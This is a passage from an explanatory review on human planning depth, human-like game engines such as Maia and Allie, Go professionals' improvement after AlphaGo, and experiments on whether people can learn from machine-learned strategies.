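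Planning depth also increases with practice. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, even though they were playing slightly faster by the end. A cap set at a participant's depth in the first session would have been about a ply too low by the fifth. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points over the same period. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 people who played 100 games each on a phone app, depth also rose by almost one ply.

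When the time limit rose from 5 to 20 seconds a move, participants searched roughly 0.6 ply deeper but played no better. They overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the deeper search.

"Human scale" is a range that depends on the person, the task and how much practice the person has had. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), people were given problems that required planning through one to eight subgoals, and they tended to start with the shallowest plan that would work. In a three-step task described in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, older adults planned less deeply than younger ones. The model of new players in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* searches less deeply than the paper's comparison model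 of expert players. Five ply is a reasonable figure for practised players of one board game, but nobody can convert it into a number of seconds for a driver or a number of steps for an accounts program.

### What people leave out

People look further down some branches than others, which a single depth figure also leaves out. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a map of six states. From each state, two keys led to two other states, and each move won or lost money. Participants had to plan sequences of two to eight moves, and eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences. A few moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, and the largest gain was 140.

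The researchers compared models in which a person stops thinking along a branch with some probability at each step. The models fitted better if this probability could be higher just after a large loss, and it was higher for 40 of the 46 participants. In the group with losses of 140, stopping at the loss, or pruning, did not reduce earnings, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes went through the loss to a larger gain, yet people pruned just as readily and earned less. They weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but that did not account for the pruning. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* later replicated the main result.

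Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* instead explains it as a sensible choice, because after a large loss a branch has so little chance of overtaking the best alternative that it isn't worth examining. A simulated planner built on this idea pruned more as the loss grew. A reflex more easily explains why people prune even when doing so loses money, though a planner who is unsure what follows a large loss could make the same mistake. On either account, a person may follow a pleasant line for five moves and abandon an unpleasant one after the first, whereas a program with a depth cap follows both to the same depth.

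People also simplify the problem before they start to plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked 161 people to steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in a different arrangement. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers had predicted these ratings with a formula:

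value of a representation = value of the plan it leads to − number of obstacles in it

The formula subtracted one point for each step through the maze and one for each obstacle kept in mind, so an obstacle was worth including only if ignoring it would waste more than one step. Participants' ratings followed the formula's predictions. In a second set of mazes, some obstacles lay far from the best route but still mattered for finding it, and the formula also predicted which obstacles people could recall. Other participants saw the same patterns without planning, or followed a marked trail through the maze, and what they remembered did not fully explain the result.

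To apply the formula, Ho and colleagues planned a route with each of the 128 possible subsets of the seven obstacles. This takes far more work than planning once with all seven. The formula describes which simplifications people use, but people must find them by some method that takes less computation, and nobody has identified it. A designer who limits a program's memory to two obstacles faces the same problem, because the limit does not determine which two the program will keep.

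People also simplify planning by dividing the problem. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* reviews studies in which people grouped locations into clusters and planned from cluster to cluster. When two routes were equally long, they preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters. The chess programs Michie favoured similarly break an endgame into stages, each with its own goals. Capping a program's search depth does not produce this structure.

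### When thinking stops paying

Choosing as well as limited time, memory and computation allow is called bounded rationality. Resource-rational analysis makes the idea exact by putting a price on thought. The best amount of thinking is the amount that maximises

expected value of the chosen action − cost of the computation

The maze formula is a special case in which the cost is the number of obstacles. A simpler case uses the payoffs of Mouselab, a laboratory planning task, as set in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a player must take one of two closed boxes. Each is equally likely to contain −4, −2, 2 or 4 points, and the player loses 1 point for each box they look inside.

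| Boxes inspected | Expected points from the box taken | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.75 | 2 | −0.25 |

The first look is worthwhile because the player can keep a good box or swap a bad one for the unknown box, which is worth 0 on average. A second look helps only if it might change the choice, which it can't if the first box contains 4 or −4, the highest and lowest possible values. If the first box contains 2, the second look helps only if the other box holds 4. That gives a one in four chance of gaining 2 points, so the look is worth half a point on average. If the first box contains −2, the second look helps only if it reveals a −4, which is also worth half a point on average. Since the second look subtracts a full point, the player should stop after the first.

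If every payoff were ten times as large and each look still deducted 1 point, the second look would be worth 5 points whenever the first box contained 20 or −20, and the player should take it. A resource-rational player therefore does not plan to a fixed depth, and a program capped at one look would match this player only in the first game. An observer could predict when the player will stop only by knowing both the stakes and how burdensome the player finds thinking.

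### Inferring a budget from actions

The usual way to model imperfect choices is to assume that people know the value of each option and choose with some random error. Such a model predicts more mistakes when two options are close in value. It does not predict more mistakes when the better option is harder to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead assume that the agent runs a planning algorithm for a limited number of steps, its budget, and then acts on whatever it has found. The budget may vary from move to move, so the probability of an action is

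P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action, given that budget)

summed over all possible budgets. The observer looks for the goals and the distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable. This is affordable for algorithms that improve their answer step by step, because one run at the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

For example, suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to look one or three steps ahead. The agent then makes a move that a three-step planner would make with probability 0.8 and a one-step planner with probability 0.2. The observer should put the chance that the agent looks three steps ahead at 80%, and at 94% after a second such move. If both planners would make the same move, the observer learns nothing about how far ahead the agent looks.

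Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

- In mazes, they simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' actions, against 20% for the random-error model.
- In a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three, the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. The method identified the intended colour no better than its rivals, at about 83–84%. But it assigned no such reasoning to the weakest pairs of players and some to the stronger ones.
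- In human chess games, it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best rival and 42.1% for a network that imitated players without searching. The inferred budgets rose with the players' ratings and with the time they had.

The method succeeded clearly only on artificial agents that planned in the way it assumes. For people, the inferred budgets vary sensibly with skill and difficulty, but knowing them makes predictions only slightly more accurate. In chess, most of the accuracy came from the network's learned predictions of which moves people play, before any search.

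Dubey and colleagues recently simulated planners that looked one, two or three steps ahead and tried to tell them apart by their choices in trees of different sizes. In the smallest tree, the three behaved alike, and identification was no better than chance. With five recorded attempts in a tree five levels deep, they identified the horizon about 69% of the time. People who watch a system only on easy tasks may therefore be unable to tell how far ahead it plans.

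Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allowed planning depth to change from moment to moment. They modelled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their model combines planners of different depths that share the same goals, and it learns which depths to weight most heavily in each situation. It predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard model that plans without a limit. With the mix of depths held fixed within each attempt, it predicted 62% and 68%, so some of the gain came from letting depth vary.

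A network that copied people's actions did better still, with 69% and 79%, and on the motorway a simple rule based on the time to a collision matched it. Limited planners thus describe people better than unlimited ones, but neither predicts actions as well as direct imitation. Kim and colleagues also point out that many combinations of goals and planning methods produce the same behaviour. A driver who stays behind a lorry may not have looked far enough ahead to see the gap, or may have seen it and preferred to stay. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds a third possibility, that the driver planned well but left some cars out of the plan. It builds on the maze work to infer such gaps in attention from behaviour.

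### Whether a shallow planner is predictable

Limiting a program to planning only a few steps ahead, as people do, does not ensure that people can predict it, because it may judge positions differently. For example, if a chess program looks one ply ahead and only counts the pieces, people can anticipate that it will take a free pawn. Another program could also look one ply ahead, but score each of its 35 or so possible moves with a large neural network and play the highest. Nobody can do that calculation mentally.

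A capped program would not search as people do, even if it scored positions the same way. A program that examines every sequence of four moves from an empty four-in-a-row board must consider about 1.4 million sequences (36 × 35 × 34 × 33). The model fitted to people searches slightly deeper than four moves with a few hundred expansions, because it concentrates on promising lines and overlooks some patterns. When van Opheusden and colleagues stopped their model from overlooking patterns, it favoured winning or blocking moves that people had missed. Eye tracking showed that in most of the example positions, the participant had never looked at the square where that move would be played.

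*Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* found that people searching for a win in a board game systematically concentrated on the lines that their own last move had opened up and missed winning moves by the opponent. A program that examines every sequence up to a cap of two ply, or one move by each player, finds all of the opponent's immediate wins. It would therefore surprise people in these positions, even though it plans less deeply than most of them.

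People might find a program easier to predict if it also shared their pattern weights and oversights. In one experiment, 30 people who knew the game watched short clips of play, half from human games and half from the fitted model, and identified the source correctly only 55.4% of the time. This doesn't show that they could predict the model's play, because they weren't asked to guess the next move. Even when fitted to a particular player, the model predicted fewer than half of that player's moves. It also copies human blunders, which a designer would rarely want.

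These studies contain little about verification. A person who can think five ply ahead can probably retrace a five-ply line if the program displays it, but retracing the line does not show that the program's move is the best one.

The 30 people who gained 90 Elo points over five sessions played against programs built on almost the same human-like model. The programs used settings taken from earlier participants, and some had a larger search tree or fewer oversights. Playing against human-like programs may have helped people learn, but no comparison group trained against a different kind of opponent, so the improvement may have come from practice alone.

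## What recorded games show about limited and unlimited engines

The four-in-a-row researchers fitted a limited planner to people, one player at a time. Chess websites instead take a program far stronger than any person and limit its search until ordinary players have a chance against it. Lichess, a free chess site, has offered eight such opponents, all the same engine with different depth limits. The limits make the games even, but an engine can win half its games against a person and still play quite differently, just as two students can both score 60% in an exam and get different questions wrong.

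### The attenuation question

Attenuation means weakening a strong system by reducing one setting, such as search depth, until it performs at a human level. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) asked whether attenuation also makes a system's individual choices more like people's. They sorted Lichess games into nine bands by the players' Elo ratings, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and drew 10,000 games for each band. They excluded the first ten ply, which many players memorize, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock, leaving about 500,000 positions in each band.

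The measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the human played. An engine that played like a person rated 1300 would match many human moves, and it would match the moves of players rated about 1300 more often than those of weaker or stronger players.

The researchers tested Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, with its depth capped at every level from 1 to 15 ply. The highest share of human moves it matched in any band was 39.1% at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5, 39.8% at depth 9 and 41.1% at depth 15. Five ply is roughly the depth at which the fitted model matched practised four-in-a-row players. Chess is a different game, but a designer who used that depth as a human-scale cap would have chosen the worst match among the depths reported in detail.

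Each of these versions also matched the moves of players rated 1900–1999 best, even the version that looked only one ply ahead. For almost any player, even a fairly weak one, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions of Stockfish, although it plays far better than that player. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy but differed a lot in strength. Lowering the depth limit therefore weakens Stockfish in a way that has little to do with how people are weak. A plausible reason, consistent with the four-in-a-row results, is that people overlook moves at any depth, whereas a depth limit hides only the moves beyond it.

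Limiting an engine's training did no better. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, starts from random moves and improves by playing against itself, so anyone can get a weaker version by using a copy from early in training. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight such copies. Of those they list, the weakest matched at most 26.3% of human players' moves in any rating band and the strongest at most 46.0%, but each copy did about equally well in every band. One mid-strength copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

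An engine often chooses different moves when its search is limited to different depths. Stockfish at depth 5 chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 in 47% of positions. A person who had learned to anticipate the engine at one depth would have to learn again after the limit changed.

### Training on people instead

The same researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but is trained on human games to predict the move a person played, whether or not it was good. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Maia predicts a move in one forward pass, without search, from the current position and the 12 ply before it.

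Each copy predicted moves most accurately in or near the rating band it had learned from, with peak accuracy between 50.8% and 52.9%. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 copy predicted the moves of players rated 1100. That equalled the best result of any Stockfish or Leela version in any of the nine bands. Adding a search of ten rollouts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference.

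*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) suggests that engines play unlike people because of their training rather than their search. Siu and Istead ran a Leela network without any search and found that it matched 41.3% of human moves in fast games. They then left that network unchanged and attached a second one, which was trained on human games and also reads a written description of the players. The combination matched 55.5%. Neither version searched, so the 14-point gain came from what the second network had learned about people.

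Other predictors have since overtaken Maia. Maia-2 replaced the nine copies with one network that adjusts to the players' ratings. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, which reads a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads words. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, the most accurate predictor so far on that paper's test. The results below are all for the same 884,049 positions from games of a few minutes per player, so they can be compared with each other but not exactly with the 2020 figures.

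| Program | Search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | None | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | About 50 rollouts a move | 55.9% |
| Allie | None | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | None | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | None | 52.0% |
| Maia, using the copy nearest the players' rating | None | 51.6% |

Maia-3 has fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and still predicts human moves better without search, most clearly for strong players. A network that runs no search could still plan internally. When Monroe and colleagues used the same network design in Leela, trained on engine games, Leela became more than 100 Elo points stronger. A design that predicts people well can therefore also play well, depending on its training data.

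Some of the progress in predicting human moves came from information that an engine hardly needs to find the best move. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, trained a small network on somewhat slower games, of 8 to 25 minutes. It matched 47.6% of moves when given only the board and the players' ratings, 52.9% when the last twenty moves were added, and 55.2% when the time control and the clock were added as well. A person's next move depends on how the position arose, perhaps because the person is in the middle of a plan or short of time. Capping an engine's search depth doesn't make it respond to the earlier moves or the clock.

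### Why added search hurt in one test and helped in another

In 2020, adding search to Maia made it worse. A year later, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, set one parameter differently when they added search to the same Maia networks, and the networks got better.

In a search by rollouts, the network assigns each possible move a probability. As the search tries out moves, it favours those that have scored well so far and those with high probabilities. A constant sets how much weight the probabilities get. If it is very large, the search ends up with the network's original preferences, and if it is close to zero, the search picks whatever has scored best. The earlier test had used the settings of a standard engine, which is designed to win games. In Maia, though, the probabilities are a forecast of human play, so the constant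 determines how closely the search keeps to human choices.

KL-regularised search makes this explicit. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that also shows how far best-of-n sampling moves a model from its usual output. The program looks for the set of move probabilities that maximises

expected result − λ × divergence from human play

where λ (lambda) is the price of departing from what people do. For a single choice whose values are known, the best probabilities follow a simple rule:

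probability of a move ∝ human probability × e^(value/λ)

Suppose people play move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, and the search scores A at 0 and B at 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. With λ = 10, the program plays B 21% of the time, about as often as people do. With λ = 0.5 it plays B 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.1, 97%. The program never plays a move whose human probability is zero, however strong the move is.

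The rule also limits how far the program can depart from human play, much as a quantilizer does. Values lie between −1 and 1, so with λ = 0.5 no move can become more than e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as it is for humans. A penalty on divergence can fail if the score sometimes contains enormous errors, but in a game no error can exceed the difference between a win and a loss.

Jacob and colleagues tested a range of settings in chess and Go, with 50 rollouts per move. (Ordinary rollout search measures the divergence in the opposite direction to the formula above, but they did not find the difference critical.) The table shows the share of human moves matched.

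| Players predicted | No search | Strong pull towards human play (constant 5) | Medium pull (constant 2) | Weak pull (constant 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Every column with search uses the same number of rollouts. Whether search made a program more or less like people depended on how strongly it kept to human choices, and a cap on rollouts alone would not have determined this. Search also improved predictions more for stronger chess players, as one would expect if they plan further ahead. Even for them the gain was only about one point, so most of what these programs predict comes from the network's forecast. But search made the programs much stronger. In chess and Go, the versions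 with well-chosen settings won more than 85% of their games against the same network without search.

The board game Diplomacy separates depth from likeness to people even more clearly. Seven players move at the same time, and in the version tested they could not talk to each other. Each program considered up to 30 likely actions for each player and looked one turn ahead. Without a penalty for departing from human play, this search scored well but predicted people poorly. With the penalty set at λ = 0.1, it predicted people as well as a network that only imitated them, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than the search without a penalty and predicted people about 6% better. All of these searches looked one turn ahead, so depth cannot explain the differences between them.

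### Search where people would stop to think

Besides predicting the next move, Allie's network predicts how many seconds a person would spend on it and who will win. The predicted times correlate well with the real ones (0.70). Allie sets the number of rollouts in proportion to the predicted time, so it searches more in positions where a person would think longer. It averages about 50 rollouts a move, while AlphaZero-type engines search tens of thousands of positions or more.

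The search raised move-matching accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%, barely outside the margin of error, but it had a large effect in real games. Zhang and colleagues arranged 7,483 games on Lichess between 2,412 people and five programs: four versions of Allie and the original Maia. For each version, they grouped the opponents by rating, calculated the rating implied by the program's results against each group, and compared it with the group's average rating. The average gap was 127 Elo points for Allie without search, 80 with 50 rollouts for every move, and 49 with rollouts in proportion to thinking time. Against opponents rated about 2500, the top 0.4% of Lichess players, the three versions performed at 2136, 2318 and 2528.

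So search hardly changed how often Allie matched people's moves, but made it almost 400 points stronger against the best players. Both can be true because accuracy counts every position equally, while a single blunder can decide a game. If a program gave away a piece once in 40 moves and otherwise chose exactly as a strong player would, its accuracy would fall by only 2.5 percentage points, but it would probably lose most of its games against strong opponents. Accuracy was also averaged over players of all ratings, and search improved it only for those rated about 2300 or higher. Random choice explains part of the remaining difference. Without search, Allie picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes plays an unlikely bad one. But a version that always played the most likely move for a 2500-rated player still performed at only 2260 against such opponents.

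The search results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Search under engine settings makes a program match human moves less often, but search that stays close to a forecast of human play matches them about as often as no search, or slightly more often. It also corrects the mistakes that strong players wouldn't make.

One result does not fit this account neatly. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to each of 16 leading players of the twentieth century, then added a search of 100 rollouts. Accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, even though they had set the constant to 1.5, close to values that had helped Maia predict players rated 1900. They attribute the fall to broader exploration but did not test other settings.

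The researchers also compared how often the program and the player made different kinds of moves. They placed every move on a map that groups similar moves, divided the map into 225 cells, and measured how differently the two spread their moves over the cells, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum). Search reduced the average difference from 0.141 to 0.101, while two sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046. A program can thus make a certain kind of move about as often as Fischer did, but in different positions. The researchers warn that search may simply have smoothed out the program's habits. Either way, the resemblance appears only over thousands of positions, so it doesn't help an observer predict the next move.

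### What a matched move tells an observer

Here, too, the programs are predicting people's moves, but the results can also be used to estimate how well people would predict the programs. Suppose an observer guesses a program's next move by asking, "What would I play here?" The guess is right whenever the program chooses the move the observer would play, so the observer's success rate is the program's move-matching accuracy for players like that observer. For a player rated about 1900, this method would work 35% of the time with Stockfish at depth 5, 41% at depth 15 and 53% with the version of Maia trained on such players.

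These figures are estimates for one simple method. Observers might do better once they knew how an engine tends to play, or worse if they had to guess quickly. None of these researchers asked people to predict a program's moves, so the records are good but indirect evidence of how well people can do this.

People also differ from one another, so a program doesn't need a perfect score to be as predictable as a person. If half of all players choose one move in a position, 30% another and 20% a third, a program that always plays the most popular move matches 50% of them. Two players picked at random agree only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), so in such a position the program is easier to anticipate than another person. It loses this advantage if it picks moves at random in proportion to their popularity, as Allie does to seem natural. Siu and Istead calculated that Allie without search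 matches human moves 56.4% of the time if it plays its most likely move, and 44.1% if it draws one at random in this way.

An average also doesn't show which positions the matches occur in. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, every program did better when one move was clearly best, such as recapturing a piece. Observers need the least help in those positions. Anticipating a move is harder when several are about equally good, and the average gives little indication of how much harder.

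Matching human moves is much weaker evidence about verification, because the test counts a matched blunder as a success. Maia predicts people's large errors better than Leela does. A beginner who uses a version of Maia trained on beginners' games will find its moves familiar, including many of the bad ones, and will have trouble noticing what is wrong with them. The program is like a second person checking a calculation who tends to forget the same step as the first, so their agreement proves little. A match is still some evidence for a move, because a person who chose it independently usually had a reason. But verification usually requires knowing the reasons, and Rautureau points out in *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents* that a program that imitates play can show which decisions people make without showing how or why they make them.

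Another result from the same records may be more useful for verification. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a person was about to blunder, defined as making a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. The network did considerably better than simpler methods. It could mark the positions where a human check is least reliable, whether or not the program under review has a limited search. The move predictors can't easily do this. Otter, for example, predicts too few blunders because it learns to predict the most common move, and most players avoid any particular blunder.

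### Go players after AlphaGo

Recorded games also provide evidence about learning from programs without a human-scale limit. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, and over the next year or so programs of similar strength became available to players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game.

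Researchers graded each move in recorded Go games with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player's move is three points worse and scores 97. After adjusting for who was playing, the researchers found that scores changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo and then rose sharply.

After 2016, professionals also began to play new sequences earlier in the game. The first move that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game had been coming later for decades, as it naturally does when more games accumulate. These first new moves also became better. Before the programs appeared, they scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60.

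Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' openings, as a student might memorise answers without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that agreed with KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so memorised openings are of little use. Moves 21 to 50 had improved as well.
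- Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would break off.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record and dated them just before the superhuman programs appeared, so that a sequence copied from such games would no longer count as new. Players still departed from known sequences earlier than before.

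Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. The players seem to have learned something they could apply in new positions, so this is better evidence of learning than a rise in opening scores alone would be. Shin and colleagues say that other researchers have confirmed the rise in quality, citing an earlier version of *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023).

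The records are less informative about the cause. The programs became available to every professional at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. The data also don't show who studied with a program, for how long or in what way. Something else that changed around 2016 could have contributed, although a sharp rise after 66 nearly flat years makes a coincidence unlikely. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement or merely accompanied it. The grading adds uncertainty because KataGo belongs to the same family of programs the players studied. If these programs overrate the same moves, players who adopted those moves would score higher without playing better.

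The professionals apparently learned from programs that search far beyond human range, so experts don't need a program limited to human scale in order to learn from it. But Jacob and colleagues note that people find such programs' moves hard to understand even when they can question the program's analysis interactively. The records include no group of professionals who trained only with limited programs, so we can't determine from them whether such players would have learned more or faster.

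## Experiments on whether people can follow and learn from machine strategies

The records of Go professionals include no comparison group without access to the programs, but experimenters can create one. They give a machine's strategy to one group of people but not another, then test both on new problems. Most of these experiments measure learning. A few measure whether people can predict what a program will do or catch its mistakes. People who do well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

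### One expert and a complete table

In the 1980s, Michie's group wanted to know how much an expert could learn from a table of perfect play. Ken Thompson had computed such a table for the chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. It showed that the bishops nearly always win, though they may need as many as 66 moves. Players had long thought that the side with the knight could often draw. John Roycroft, an authority on chess endings, studied this ending and then took a test of his play, which he described in *Expert Against Oracle*. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that he achieved at least partial mastery of the ending but could not master all of it.

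Roycroft got further than the two masters in Toronto, but he had time to study, while they played against Thompson's queen-against-rook table over the board. He was also the only participant in his experiment, and nobody of similar skill studied the same ending without a table, so we can't tell how much of his progress came from using one.

Partial knowledge can be enough to win a game. At a tournament in Linares in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game in a position that could lead to the same ending. *A Database as a Second* describes how Timman prepared from published computer analysis and beat Speelman. He needed to understand only the positions that could arise from that game, and other people had already turned the table into analysis he could read.

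Michie's group moved on to a harder ending, king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest possible wins and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that the problem's complexity had awed the others, though they may have had other reasons for not replying. The researchers knew of only one way to verify the table, which was to compute a second table from scratch and compare the two.

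### A standard for teaching

Michie wanted machines to teach experts what the experts could not work out from a table by themselves. In 1988 he distinguished three grades of machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its rules to people, who then do better than people who have studied only the data. Quinlan's decision tree meets only the strong standard, because it baffled a chess master.

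The first documented test of the ultra-strong standard came thirty years later, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018). It used a made-up chemistry in which some pairs of substances react and give off heat. The hidden rule for which pairs react had the same structure as "grandparent". A pair reacts if a chain of two links leads from one substance to the other, and each link can be either of two kinds. A program called Metagol worked out the rule from examples. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and the programming language in which Metagol writes its rules.

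Twenty-two of the students got the examples and tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and one was right. The 21 who hadn't found the rule then averaged 1.76 correct answers on seven questions about new cases. After the researchers showed them Metagol's rule, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. A separate group of 21, who saw the rule from the start, averaged 4.33, and the difference from 5.24 may be due to chance.

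These students could apply a rule that almost none of them could find. This meets Michie's standard, but the test doesn't depend on a machine having produced the rule. A textbook with the same four lines would presumably have helped as much.

Muggleton and colleagues also asked 78 students to apply definitions of family relations, and the results suggest that a definition's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. "Great-grandparent" takes eight rules to write out in full, or three if the definition first introduces "parent". "Ancestor" takes four, but its definition refers to itself, because an ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor. A reader has to keep track of unfinished steps while applying it. The students averaged about 6.2 out of seven on "great-grandparent" and 4.2 on "ancestor", and fewer than half recognised what the "ancestor" rules meant. Everyone did "ancestor"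 last, so tiredness may have contributed to the lower scores.

The intermediate concept "parent" helped less than Michie's enthusiasm for hierarchies would suggest. It reduced eight rules to three, but this raised scores only when the names were meaningless and students had not first tried to name the relation. Even that result could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

### The cognitive window

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) sets two conditions that a machine's rules must meet to help a learner, one on length and one on mental effort. It calls the range that meets both the cognitive window, which is closely related to Michie's human window.

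The size condition treats a learner as someone who searches through possible sets of rules for one that fits. The number of possible sets is

(m × p^(j+1))ⁿ

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p the number of concepts a rule can mention, j the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of rules. A rule has one conclusion and up to j conditions. That makes j + 1 places to fill, each with any of the p concepts. In the game that Ai and colleagues used, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules. Two rules give 1,024 possible sets, four give about a million, and seven give 34 billion. If the machine's rules come from a larger space than a group of people can search, Ai and colleagues predict that an explanation will make the group worse at the task.

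The condition on mental effort compares applying the machine's rules with solving the problem by basic steps alone. Ai and colleagues measure the effort of each by counting the symbols a person handles. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each of the nine squares and one for the board itself, and working out a single move comes to 34. If the machine's rules take as much effort as the basic method, they should not help.

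To test the two conditions, the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, because most adults already play the original well. The board has nine territories on three islands, each marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The main comparison had two groups of 29 people, all recruited online and all with middling scores on a first test. Everyone practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. One group also got explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. Both groups then took a second test, with five positions of each type.

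A "pair" in the table means two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

| Win available in | The program's rule | Short enough? | Easier than basic steps? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | Complete a set of three | Yes | No | None observed |
| Two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Yes | Yes | Scores higher than without it (p = 0.028) |
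| Three moves | Make exactly one pair, so that the opponent must block it and a two-move win follows | No, seven rules in full | Yes | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

The pattern fits both conditions. The one-move rule matches what people would do anyway. The two-move rule saves them work, because they can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies. The researchers believe people learned part of the three-move rule and applied it as if it were the whole rule. None of the participants who were asked to describe their strategies in writing gave a good description of the three-move strategy.

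The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. All of it comes from one game with three types of position. Under a strict correction for testing three types, which requires p below 0.017, only the harmful effect would be significant. The researchers also estimated how many rules people could handle (two for the online participants, four for university students) partly from the written answers in the same study, so the size condition describes these results more than it predicted them. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, at a London university, a German school and online, found no consistent effect.

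If the estimates are roughly right, limits on the size of a strategy would have to be very tight. An early program for learning chess endings used up to seven rules per definition, plus or minus two, based on an estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. In the Island Game, people had trouble below that number.

Limiting a program's search depth doesn't ensure that people can learn from its strategies. A win in three moves lies five ply ahead, which is about as far as practised four-in-a-row players plan, according to the fitted model. A program limited to that depth could still find the three-move strategy, but people in this trial got worse at it when they read the explanation.

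### Teaching in smaller steps

A teacher can also present a long strategy in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught merge sort to people with no background in programming. Merge sort puts a list in order by repeatedly combining short ordered lists into longer ones. To combine 2, 7 with 3, 5, you compare the first numbers, take the 2, compare 7 with 3, take the 3, and so on. Some participants learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. In each group, only some saw explanations of merging that came from machine-learned rules.

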